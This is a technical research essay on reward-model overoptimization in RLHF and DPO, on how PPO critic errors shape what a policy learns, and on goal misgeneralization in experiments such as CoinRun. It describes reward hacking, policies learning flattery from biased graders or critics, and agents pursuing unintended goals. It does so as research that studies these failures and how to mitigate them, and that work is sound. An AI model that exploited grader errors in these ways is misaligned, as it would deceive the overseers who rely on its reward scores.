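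The theory also helps explain the decline by showing that it wouldn't occur under ideal conditions. In the proof, the proxy gives each reply its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a reply gets an average score if the data contain no information about it. Optimizing harder against such a proxy never lowers the expected gold reward, which levels off. An ordinary reward model doesn't default to the average for unfamiliar replies. It scores some of them much too high, and optimization favors those replies.

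### Training without a separate reward model

DPO has the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted this pattern well, but their best-of-n formula fitted it about equally well. When the constraint was weak, most runs peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

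DPO trains no separate reward model, but its policy defines an implicit one, β · log(π/π₀), where β is again the strength of the KL constraint. The preference data constrain this implicit reward only on the replies they contain. Suppose labelers compared the same two replies twice and preferred a different one each time. The DPO loss is then minimized whenever π/π₀ is the same for both replies, even if the policy puts nearly all its probability on a third reply that nobody compared.

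Model size also mattered more here than in the OpenAI experiment. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. That makes sense if the policy doubles as the reward model, since a bigger policy is then also a bigger reward model. This double role also means that DPO leaves no separate network to discard or audit, although anyone who has both the policy and its starting model can compute the implicit reward.

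### Remedies

If the problem is excessive scores on unfamiliar replies, a natural remedy is to make the score more cautious. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest of the five, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With 25% of the labels flipped at random, best-of-n still overoptimized against the plain average, but not against either of the two more cautious scores. Under PPO, the cautious scores reduced the decline, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it without making the policy noticeably worse. With a single reward model, removing the decline required a penalty of 0.2, which did make the final policy noticeably worse.

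An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

Averaging five models with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to 20% of σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models cuts it only to 60%, and even infinitely many models would leave 50%. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that shared errors can't be detected from the models' own scores, because they cause no disagreement. Detecting them requires an outside measure of quality, and noise in that measure is indistinguishable from a shared error.

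The test by Coste and colleagues was favorable to ensembles because the data contained no systematic bias for all five models to learn. The gold model was right by definition, and the label noise was random. If stressed labelers had favored validating replies, all five models would probably have learned to favor them too. Building the ensemble from different base models should help with biases that come from pretraining, but not with biases in the labels.

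Several proposals build caution into the score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-n by subtracting a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each reply's score. If the full uncertainty is subtracted, a reply that scores 3.0 with an uncertainty of 2.0 drops to 1.0 and loses to one that scores 2.5 with an uncertainty of 0.2, which drops only to 2.3. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for reward models that output a distribution of possible rewards, from which a cautious score can be computed. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adds a similar correction to DPO. All of these methods depend on the uncertainty being high where the score is wrong. They would miss a bias that appears throughout the preference data, because the reward model's uncertainty is likely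 to be low where the data contains plenty of evidence for the bias.

Another option is to collect new preferences on the current policy's replies and retrain the reward model, so that its training data covers those replies. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, covering a distance d in k equal rounds instead of one adds β · d · log k to the gold reward, if α and β stay the same across rounds and the distances add up. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds with small open models. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, especially when each new reward model was trained on all the preferences collected so far. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

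Results also depended on which policy each round started from. Starting from the original fine-tuned model was the most robust choice. Policies carried over from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even though the reward model had improved.

### Which checkpoint ships

A training run produces a series of saved versions of the policy, called checkpoints, and the developer releases one of them. That choice determines how much of the proxy's error the released policy carries. The table uses the earlier illustrative coefficients and assumes that the proxy score rises linearly with d, which was only roughly true in the experiments.

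| Checkpoint | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy score | Gold reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the KL divergence of the peak | 3.7 | 1.92 | 1.29 | 0.63 |
| Peak gold reward | 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Twice the KL divergence of the peak | 14.8 | 3.84 | 1.26 | 2.59 |
| Gain back to zero | 54.6 | 7.39 | 0.00 | 7.39 |

The top of the curve is quite flat. Whatever α and β are, stopping at half the peak's KL divergence loses only 5% of the gain in gold reward, and going to twice the peak's loses 8%. Over the same range, the gap between proxy and gold reward grows from 0.63 to 2.59 in this example. Two checkpoints with nearly the same average quality can therefore have learned very different amounts of the reward model's error. This is a good reason for a developer who cares about safety as well as average quality to stop before the peak.

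Optimizing too far against a reward model can substantially lower a policy's gold rating in real runs. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, the policy reached a gold rating of 803 on a chess-style Elo scale, then fell to 501 by step 460. By then, a policy trained against an off-the-shelf judge had a higher rating, 542. Across the eight matched settings, policies lost an average of 60 points between their peak and last checkpoint with direct judges, and 130 with reasoning judges.

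Even the checkpoint with the highest gold rating can have obvious flaws. In one run with a direct judge, 94% of that checkpoint's stories opened with the same line. Gold reward also misses any errors the labelers make, because these experiments treat the gold model as infallible. If the labels favor flattery, a policy can keep becoming more flattering until gold reward peaks.

Outside such experiments, developers have no gold score, and they can't locate the peak in quality from the proxy score because it usually keeps rising after quality has started to fall. To find the peak, they need fresh human comparisons of several checkpoints, or a grader that wasn't used in training and doesn't share the reward model's errors.

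## Can a wrong critic change what PPO teaches?

PPO can go wrong even with a perfect grader, because the critic's predictions can be wrong. These errors make training noisier, and they can also change what it teaches on average. The standard reassurance that they only add noise depends on conditions that many training runs don't meet.

### Why a wrong prediction can cancel out

Let s be the text so far, a the next token, and b(s) the critic's prediction, which researchers call a baseline. The baseline depends on the text but not on which token the policy picks next. Subtracting it from the reward therefore changes the expected update by −b(s) times

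Σ π(a | s) · ∇ log π(a | s) = ∇ Σ π(a | s) = ∇ 1 = 0

where the sum runs over every possible next token. The probabilities always add up to one, so their sum has no gradient, and the baseline drops out whether it is right or wrong.

For example, suppose the policy picks token A 70% of the time and token B 30% of the time, and one parameter sets the log-odds of A. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.3 for A and −0.7 for B. If the critic's prediction is 0.2 too low, every advantage is 0.2 too high. This adds 0.06 to the update when the policy picks A and subtracts 0.14 when it picks B. Weighted by how often the policy picks each token, these changes are +0.042 and −0.042, so they cancel on average.

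A real batch contains only a sample of the possible tokens, so some of the critic's error remains as noise. That noise can have lasting effects because the policy learns from its own attempts. Suppose two answers earn 0.6 and 0.8. Baselines of 0.7 and 0 give the same expected update. But with a baseline of 0.7, trying the worse answer makes it less likely, whereas with a baseline of 0, trying either answer makes it more likely, so the policy may settle on whichever it tried first.

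*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls this committal behavior. It gives a problem with three options in which the baseline with the least noise can lead the policy to settle permanently on a worse option, however small the updates, while a noisier baseline guarantees that the policy finds the best one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures commitment by how fast the probability of all other options would shrink if the policy sampled the same option forever. It proves that the true expected reward is a safe baseline in a similar setting, and suggests that preventing early commitment may matter more than reducing noise. The proofs cover simple choice problems and an algorithm called natural policy gradient, so they don't show how often PPO gets stuck this way.

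PPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move also interferes with the cancellation. PPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch, and critic errors can change which tokens reach the limit (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*). Suppose two equally good tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the critic underestimates their value, so both advantages are positive. If the limit is 20% of the starting probability, the rare token stops gaining at 12%, while the common token's limit is 108%, which it can never reach. Chance movements toward the common token can therefore go further than movements toward the rare one.

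Many implementations also divide the advantages in a batch by their standard deviation. Large critic errors increase the standard deviation, so dividing by it shrinks the useful signal along with the noise.

### Where the error stops canceling

The most important exception comes from how PPO usually computes the advantage. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) combines the final reward with the critic's later predictions. Let V(t) be the prediction just before token t, and δ(t) = V(t+1) − V(t) the change after that token. At the last token, the actual reward R takes the place of the next prediction. With no discounting of later rewards, the advantage is

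A(t) = δ(t) + λ · δ(t+1) + λ² · δ(t+2) + …

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, all the intermediate predictions cancel and leave R − V(t), as in the worked example at the start. A lower λ gives distant changes less weight, which reduces noise but makes the advantage depend on the critic's later predictions. At λ = 0.95, a change 200 tokens away has a weight of only 0.00004. As Wei and colleagues note, the early tokens of a long answer therefore rely increasingly on the critic.

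Let e(t) be the critic's prediction minus the true expected reward, with e equal to zero once the answer has ended. Putting this into the formula gives

error in A(t) = −e(t) + (1 − λ) · [e(t+1) + λ · e(t+2) + λ² · e(t+3) + …]

The term −e(t) depends only on the text before the token, so it cancels in expectation. The other term depends on the text including the token, and therefore on which token the policy picked, so it can bias the update. It is zero if λ = 1 or if the critic is right at every later point. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) proves a bound on this bias for any fixed critic, in terms of λ and the size of the critic's error.

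Suppose the critic overrates by 0.2 any text that contains a certain phrase. The token that completes the phrase then gets an undeserved bonus of 0.2 · (1 − λⁿ), where n is the number of tokens that follow. At λ = 0.95, the bonus is 0.08 if 10 tokens follow and 0.199 if 100 do, and the latter is almost what a reward model with the same bias would have added. Unlike a frozen reward model, the critic keeps learning from actual rewards, so its error should shrink as the policy uses the phrase more often.

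### A critic that shortened answers

The clearest case of a critic changing a model's behavior comes from *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025). Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. A rule-based checker gave 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, ignoring the reasoning before it. Soon after PPO training began, answers became much shorter and accuracy fell.

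The checker did not favor short answers, so the researchers examined the critic. Following common practice, they had initialized it from a reward model, which learns to score finished answers and gave low scores to unfinished ones. The critic therefore predicted values that were too low at early tokens and rose as the answer went on. GAE adds each rise in the prediction to the advantage, which inflated the advantages of early tokens.

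Suppose the true expected reward stays constant, while the critic starts 0.6 too low and wrongly rises by 0.01 per token until it is correct after 60 tokens. At λ = 0.95, the first token's advantage is too high by

0.01 · (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁵⁹) = 0.19

If the rise continued indefinitely, the error would approach 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.

Yuan and colleagues argue that such inflated advantages made the model favor early tokens and so write shorter answers. This explanation is incomplete, because an equal bonus for every possible next token would cancel out. Based on the formula, the difference probably comes from the token that ends the answer. After 30 tokens, the critic in the example is still 0.3 too low. Ending the answer immediately replaces the low prediction with the actual reward, so the advantage of stopping is 0.3 too high. The advantage of continuing is only 0.16 too high, because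 the correction arrives gradually and λ shrinks the later part of it. The critic's error therefore raises the advantage of stopping by 0.14 relative to continuing. At λ = 1, both advantages would be 0.3 too high, and the error would cancel out.

Yuan and colleagues made two changes, and called the result Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO):

- Value pretraining: before updating the policy, they trained the critic on answers from the fixed starting policy until its predictions settled.
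- Decoupled GAE: they used λ = 1 to compute the critic's training targets but kept λ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages. With a lower λ in the targets, the final reward would hardly have reached the predictions for early tokens.

The paper's main result is a rise from 5.6 to 49.0 on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), but the two scores come from runs with different length limits. The effect is still very large when the limit is the same. With about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With 16,000, GRPO scored 38.9% and VC-PPO 48.8%. A length limit can discourage long answers, but pretraining the critic was enough to stop the collapse.

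The experiments give less evidence of how much each change contributed. The model scored 29.4% without decoupled GAE, but no reported run used decoupled GAE without pretraining. The score also varied with the amount of critic pretraining. After 100 steps of policy training, it was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The researchers suspect that the critic overfitted in the longest run.

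### Can any critic be plugged in safely?

Yuan and colleagues also claim that using an arbitrary value function in the policy gradient adds no bias. Their derivation rewrites the advantage as a weighted average of returns over different numbers of steps, minus V(t), which they correctly drop because it is a baseline. But every return that stops before the end of the answer includes the critic's prediction at the point where it stops. Those predictions remain in the formula and depend on the tokens the policy picked.

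The critic that overrates a phrase is a counterexample. If answers with and without the phrase earn the same reward, an unbiased update would leave the phrase's probability unchanged on average, but at λ = 0.95 the critic's error makes the phrase more likely. The claim holds at λ = 1 or with an exact critic. Venkatraman and colleagues reach the same conclusion and warn that lower values of λ generally introduce bias.

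Decoupled GAE is still a practical method, because training the critic toward actual final rewards should make it more accurate, which reduces the bias in the policy's advantages.

Removing the bias altogether can also hurt performance. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the AIME score was 34.3% when the policy used λ = 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Venkatraman and colleagues clearly improved results on a set of reasoning puzzles by lowering λ from 1 to 0.999888. At that value, the first token of an 8,192-token answer still receives 40% of the final signal. Developers therefore have a good reason to let some of the critic's error into training in exchange for less noise.

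### Critics that miss the decisive step

A critic can predict fairly well which answers will succeed and still miss the step that decides the outcome. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. To measure it, they stopped 64 answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with PPO at 19 intermediate points each. At each point they had the same policy finish the answer 128 to 256 times, and estimated the true value from the share that were correct. These estimates often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions hardly changed.

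They trace part of the problem to the critic's loss. When only the final answer earns a reward and λ = 1, every token in an answer has the same target R. For an answer with T tokens, predictions v(t) and average prediction v̄, the loss splits into two parts:

(1/T) · Σ (v(t) − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) · Σ (v(t) − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the answer, so any variation adds to the loss. If a correct answer has R = 1 and the critic predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31. If the critic predicted 0.5 throughout, the loss would be only 0.25.

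This explanation must be incomplete, because with unlimited data and a flexible enough critic, the same loss is lowest when every prediction equals the true expected reward, including any sharp changes. Li and colleagues also point to redundant updates. Neighboring positions share nearly all their text and have similar gradients, so training on all of them pulls their predictions together. In a maze game where they could compare the critic with the true values, predictions became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew.

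Their remedy is to train the critic at only three or four well-spaced positions in each answer. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Three randomly placed positions gave only 36.6% on the smaller model, so spacing seems to matter more than having few positions. Leaving out an extra position near the end of long answers reduced accuracy by only 1.5 points but raised the rate of repetitive text from 1.1% to 18.3%. As with the shortened answers at ByteDance, changing how the critic learned visibly changed the model's behavior.

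*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the critic at least gets the direction of change right. In one answer, a false claim that an equation had only one solution cut the estimated chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the critic's prediction rose by about 4. Over many answers, the critic did no better than chance, agreeing with the estimates on direction 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint tested and 45.9% at the last.

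Wang and colleagues redesigned the critic so that it adds up changes instead of predicting each value separately. By Bayes' rule, a token changes the log-odds of success by

log [P(token | the answer will succeed) / P(token | the answer will fail)]

A token that is twice as likely in successful answers as in failed ones doubles the odds of success, for example raising the probability from 50% to 67%. The new critic raised average mathematics scores by 7.0 points on a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points on an 8-billion-parameter one. But on answers from a fixed policy, it got the direction right only 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for the usual design with the same loss, so it is hard to tell whether better tracking of individual steps explains the gain. During training, the signs of its advantages agreed with the estimates 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the usual critic's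 did, which may matter more.

Both papers used λ = 1 in their main experiments, so the critic's errors should have canceled in expectation, but final scores still differed by several points. A critic whose errors cancel in expectation can evidently still affect the policy through noise, PPO's limits and the order in which the policy learns.

### Bad predictions at the start and at the cutoff

Critics tend to be least accurate at the start of training. The usual precaution is a warm-up, in which developers train the critic for a while with the policy frozen. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, did this for a 122-billion-parameter model that carries out long tasks in a computer terminal. They measured the critic by its explained variance:

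explained variance = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for one that predicts the same number every time. Without warm-up, the critic's explained variance started at −33.6. Since R − V is the advantage at λ = 1, the variance of the advantages was almost 35 times that of the rewards, so subtracting the critic's predictions had made the noise far worse. Explained variance stayed below zero for 30 of the 58 recorded steps. In another run, where the critic had one pass of warm-up, it was never negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The two runs also used different tasks and rewards, so warm-up may not account for the whole difference.

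A more accurate critic doesn't guarantee a better policy. In separate runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues made the critic learn faster, which raised its explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the policy's reward stayed flat. They concluded that the tasks and rewards needed attention. If nearly every attempt scores zero, even a perfect critic can't show which failed attempts came closest to success.

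Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, trained an agent to operate smartphone apps and found that the policy collapsed immediately when the critic was randomly initialized and there was no warm-up. Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, but a random critic can predict values well outside that range. A warm-up prevented the collapse. Making the critic initially predict 0.1 everywhere also prevented it, and let the policy start learning at once.

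The same project tested what to do when a crash cuts an attempt short. Standard practice is to fill in the missing reward with the critic's prediction at the cutoff. This brings the critic's error back even at λ = 1, because the full error at the cutoff enters the advantage of every earlier action. Beechey and colleagues instead assumed that an interrupted attempt would have earned nothing more, and the agent learned faster and succeeded more often.

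Assuming a value of zero at the crash is also wrong. If the agent had a 40% chance of success when the phone crashed, every action before the crash looks 0.4 worse than it should. But a critic that wrongly predicted 0.9 would have made those actions look 0.5 better than they should. A consistently pessimistic error was apparently less harmful than an unpredictable one, at least on these eight tasks.

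### Giving the critic extra information

At λ = 1, the hidden information that Venkatraman and colleagues gave their critic adds no bias as long as it is statistically independent of the policy's next token, given the text so far. A reference solution meets this condition, as do other answers to the same prompt and their rewards. The current answer's later tokens and reward do not meet it. In the extreme case, a critic given that reward would predict it perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

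GRPO technically breaks this rule because a group's average score includes the score of the answer being judged. With K answers in the group, this only multiplies every advantage by (K − 1)/K, which is harmless.

The extra information helped most on Sudoku, where the critic was given the completed grid. An ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to evaluate a move. On code prediction, the critic was given only the other answers in the group and their scores, but this still turned a slight disadvantage against GRPO into an advantage.

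A second method, TETHER, mixes the two baselines:

baseline = (1 − ρ) · average score of the other answers + ρ · critic's prediction

TETHER starts with ρ = 0 and raises ρ as the critic gets better at predicting rewards. On Sudoku, ρ ended up higher than on any other task, so the critic had become quite useful there. Yet ordinary PPO did worst on Sudoku. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the critic's poor early predictions slowed the policy's learning and that the delay compounded. If so, a critic's early errors can affect the policy even after the critic has improved. TETHER recovered much of the lost performance on Sudoku but still fell short of GRPO.

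Another way to improve a critic is to let it reason. The generative critic in *Bringing Value Models Back* reads a partial answer, writes an assessment, and rates the chance of success with a whole number from 0 to 10. Theoretical work suggests that some value functions need more sequential computation than a single pass through a network can provide. Given eight possible continuations, the generative critic picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the usual kind of critic and 12.5% for chance. On unfamiliar problems from AIME, it roughly halved the squared error. The trained policy improved much less, from 50.4% to 51.9% across six mathematics tests, and each training step required about twice as much computation.

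### PPO against GRPO

The papers that propose better critics also report results for GRPO and for PPO with a more ordinary critic, mostly on the same model and data. The table gives each method's accuracy on mathematics problems in percent.

| Source and model size | GRPO | PPO, ordinary critic | PPO, improved critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, 32 billion | 35.8 | 5.6 | 41.9 |
| Li and colleagues, 4 billion | 39.3 | 37.6 | 45.6 |
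| Li and colleagues, 8 billion | 47.9 | 48.5 | 50.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, 4 billion | 35.4 | 34.6 | 41.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, 8 billion | 38.5 | 37.5 | 45.9 |
| *Bringing Value Models Back*, 8 billion | 50.2 | 50.4 | 51.9 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because the tests differ. The ordinary critic in the last row already had Yuan and colleagues' pretraining, which may be why the improvement there is so small. Each research team also had an incentive to tune its own method more carefully than the alternatives.

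PPO does about as well as GRPO or worse with an ordinary critic, but outperforms it in every row with a better critic. The gap between the two PPO columns, a more direct measure of the critic's effect, ranges from 1.5 to 36 points.

GRPO's baseline also has errors. If a policy solves a problem half the time, the average score of seven other attempts is typically off by 0.19, and the average of 15 is still off by 0.13. When all attempts at a problem earn the same score, the policy learns nothing from them. Yang and colleagues chose PPO partly for this reason, and partly because a group of long attempts can't be used until the slowest one finishes. In their GRPO run, the model solved 51.7% of a set of terminal tasks after both 10 and 20 updates, up from 49.4% before reinforcement learning. PPO reached 64.0%, but after three full passes through the training tasks, so the results don't show how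 GRPO would have done with equal training.

### Lost ability or changed goals?

*Bringing Value Models Back* argues that value models, or critics, resist reward hacking. A process reward model, which scores each intermediate step, adds its scores to the objective, so a policy can get more reward by exploiting its mistakes. A critic only provides a baseline and leaves the objective unchanged in expectation. The paper uses this argument to favor critics over process reward models but doesn't test it in its main experiments.

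The argument is sound at λ = 1, apart from the exceptions for PPO's limits and interrupted attempts. At lower values of λ, a policy can gain by causing the critic to overestimate future reward, at least until the critic corrects its predictions. A critic also gives no protection against a flawed grader. It learns to predict whatever the grader rewards, so if flattery gets a high score, an accurate critic will help the policy learn which tokens raise that score.

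Almost all the measured harm from bad critics is lost capability, in the form of lower accuracy, slower learning and sometimes complete collapse. Shorter answers and repetitive text are changes in behavior, but they don't show that the model has acquired different values. None of the critic experiments described here tested whether a faulty critic made a policy more deceptive, more flattering or more likely to pursue an unintended goal. Most of them used mathematics problems, code or puzzles with checkable answers, where such a change would be easy to miss.

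The advantage formula shows how a wrong critic could change what the policy learns. A critic initialized from a reward model, as InstructGPT's was, could start out assigning higher values to flattering text. At λ = 0.95, that bias would act as an extra reward for flattery until training corrected it. By then the policy might already flatter more often, which would also change its later training data.

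Researchers could test this directly by adding a fixed bonus to a critic's predictions whenever a text contains flattery, while using rewards from a grader whose scores don't depend on flattery. If the formula is right, flattery should become more common at λ = 0.95 but show little or no systematic increase at λ = 1. Letting training correct the critic partway through would then show whether the model keeps flattering after the error is gone.

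## Does the policy take over the critic's goal?

A policy need not rank situations the way its critic does, even if the critic's errors make the policy flatter people more. In the best-known experiment that compared a critic with its policy, the two did not match. An auditor could therefore be wrong to treat the situations the critic scores highest as the agent's goal. Auditors may still rely on the critic because it gives each situation a single number, which makes it much easier to read than a policy.

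### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that keep their skills in a new situation but use them to pursue an unintended goal. This differs from losing the skills, as when an agent gets stuck or moves at random. Their formal definition asks which of two explanations fits the agent's path better. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low and, on average,

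P(path | pursuit of some goal) > P(path | fixed reactions to what is in front of the agent)

They checked this on scripted paths through a grid. A path to the place where the goal used to be was millions of times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. A path that wandered until it met a memorized route fit the second better.

The main experiment used CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and touching it ended the level. After 200 million steps of PPO on 100,000 levels, the agent reached the coin reliably.

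Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, although it picked up the coin somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. The reward was correct throughout, but in training it never distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common.

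To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers showed it 950 images from different points in the game's levels, with and without a coin. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Maps of which pixels influenced the prediction highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

The policy and the critic could still have learned the same wrong goal. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. If the policy moved toward the situations its critic rated highest, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, all 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. In a typical run, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, where the coin usually was in training. They conclude that the critic had learned "move to the wall" and the policy had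 learned "move right".

According to the paper's appendix, the policy and the critic used the same convolutional layers to process the image, with separate layers on top. They had different goals despite sharing most of their visual processing.

The label "move to the wall" may overstate what the critic learned. Neither network had encountered the area beyond the wall in training, so the critic's lower predictions there may only reflect unfamiliar images. Either way, the critic's ranking didn't predict what the policy did. The experiment also doesn't measure how the critic affected the policy, because no comparison run used a better critic.

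### Why a correct critic would not have helped

In the training levels, the critic's high predictions near the wall were correct, because the agent was about to reach the coin. The critic was wrong only about situations that never came up in training, such as the end of a level without a coin.

PPO uses the critic's predictions only for situations that the policy visits in training. Suppose two critics, both separate from the policy, agree on all of those situations, but only one also predicts values correctly when the coin is moved. They would produce the same advantages and therefore, with the same random seeds, the same policy. Replacing CoinRun's critic with one that was also correct about moved coins would have changed nothing, apart from any effect through the layers shared with the policy. Langosco and colleagues note that a policy can fail even when its critic has learned the true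 value function.

Another of their games, Keys and Chests, helps show why. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an accurate critic would have predicted more reward after the agent picked up a key. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, even though it needed only half of them. The researchers didn't examine the critic in this game, but even a perfect critic would have reinforced collecting keys during training.

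### Which goal does the policy learn instead?

When several goals earn the same reward in training, which one the agent learns depends partly on which features the network learns most easily. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more in its mazes.

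Brown and Young trained 108 PPO agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some of them on two different objects in succession. They then offered the agents pairs of objects. In about 90% of the pairs held out for testing, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences in situations they had never trained on. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second.

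To explain this, they proposed a model in which training raises the value of the current goal's features just enough for the agent to pursue it. If color and shape are equally easy to learn, each changes by

(target value − current value of the goal object) / 2

With a target of 1, training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red ring, it starts with a value of 0.5 from "red", so training adds only 0.25 each to "red" and "ring". The value of "cross" stays at 0.5. The old goal is then worth 1.25 and the new one 1, so the agent would still prefer the old goal. In the fitted model, some features were easier to learn than others. This model predicted preferences better than the alternatives tested, even when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training.

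This model predicts the policy's preferences from the sequence of training goals, without representing a critic. This suggests that the training history may predict a policy's goals better than its critic does. But Brown and Young trained each agent only once, and they calculated their preference scores from the policy's choices alone. Since the agents had critics, a natural next step would be to place each agent beside different objects and check whether its critic's predictions rank the objects the same way the policy does.

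### What a separate critic changes

A critic can influence a policy even when the policy learns a different goal. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared agents whose policy and critic shared feature layers with agents that used a separate network for each. They trained both kinds of agents on the 16 Procgen games, which include CoinRun.

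The paper begins with an example of why the policy and the critic need different features. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. To act well, the policy needs only features that show whether the current part is defective, but the critic needs the number of parts left to predict future reward. A policy with only the critic's ideal features couldn't distinguish good parts from bad ones, so its best option would be to reject everything.

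Garcin and colleagues tested whether real networks specialize in this way by measuring mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The table shows how much the information in each network's features changed when PPO used separate networks instead of shared layers.

| What the features contain information about | Policy | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
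| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Most of this fits the assembly line example. Surprisingly, though, the policy's features contained 37% more information about future reward, even though the policy no longer shared any layers with a network trained to predict it. Changing the critic's training objective often changed the policy's features in the same direction, but less strongly. The critic must have affected the policy through the advantage, which was the only remaining link between them.

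Garcin and colleagues consider two explanations:

- Biased data collection: the critic changes how the policy plays, and the policy then visits situations whose images contain more information about future reward. Its features contain more because its input does.
- Implicit knowledge transfer: the advantages train the policy to extract more of this information from the same images.

To distinguish them, they calculated

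compression efficiency = information in the features / information in the images

with a maximum of 1. Under the first explanation, both quantities rise together and the ratio stays about the same. Under the second, the ratio rises. For information about future reward, it was 89.3% with shared layers and 90.1% with separate networks, a difference well within the margin of error. If the features gained 37% while the ratio hardly moved, the images must have gained roughly 36%. Direct measurements confirmed that the images contained more information about future reward.

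That comparison is flawed because the shared network made three passes over each batch of data, while the separate policy network made one and the separate critic network made nine. The agents with separate networks also played better, which could itself have changed the observations they received.

A cleaner test kept the policy and critic networks separate and gave the critic an extra training objective, MICo, which arranges the critic's features according to differences in future reward. In most cases, the images the policy collected then contained more information about future reward. The agents performed worse, so better play can't explain the change. The policy's compression efficiency rose from 90.1% to 93.9%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

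These results support biased data collection in PPO. They are weaker evidence against knowledge transfer, because a ratio that starts at 90% has little room to rise. Another measurement is some evidence for transfer. With MICo on the critic, the policy's efficiency at extracting the identity of the level rose significantly, from 52.3% to 60.4%. The policy doesn't control which level it plays, and the images contained about as much information about the level's identity as before, so the policy extracted more of it. This could help it memorize training levels instead of learning skills that work on new ones. Garcin and colleagues could not run the test properly on the other two algorithms they studied, because both are designed to train the policy's features to predict future reward.

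The critic's effect on data collection outlasts the critic, because the policy keeps what it learned from the altered data. Garcin and colleagues measured the information in the policy's features but didn't test the agents' goals. A policy can contain more information about future reward without pursuing a different goal.

*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) also changed only the critic, in a control task with two strengths of gravity. An ordinary critic's predictions settled between the correct values for the two strengths. A critic with a separate output for each strength led to a better policy, but the same critic did not help when it used one output for both. This is further evidence that a critic's errors can change how well a policy performs, but again it is not evidence that they can change the policy's goals.

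### What is known about language models

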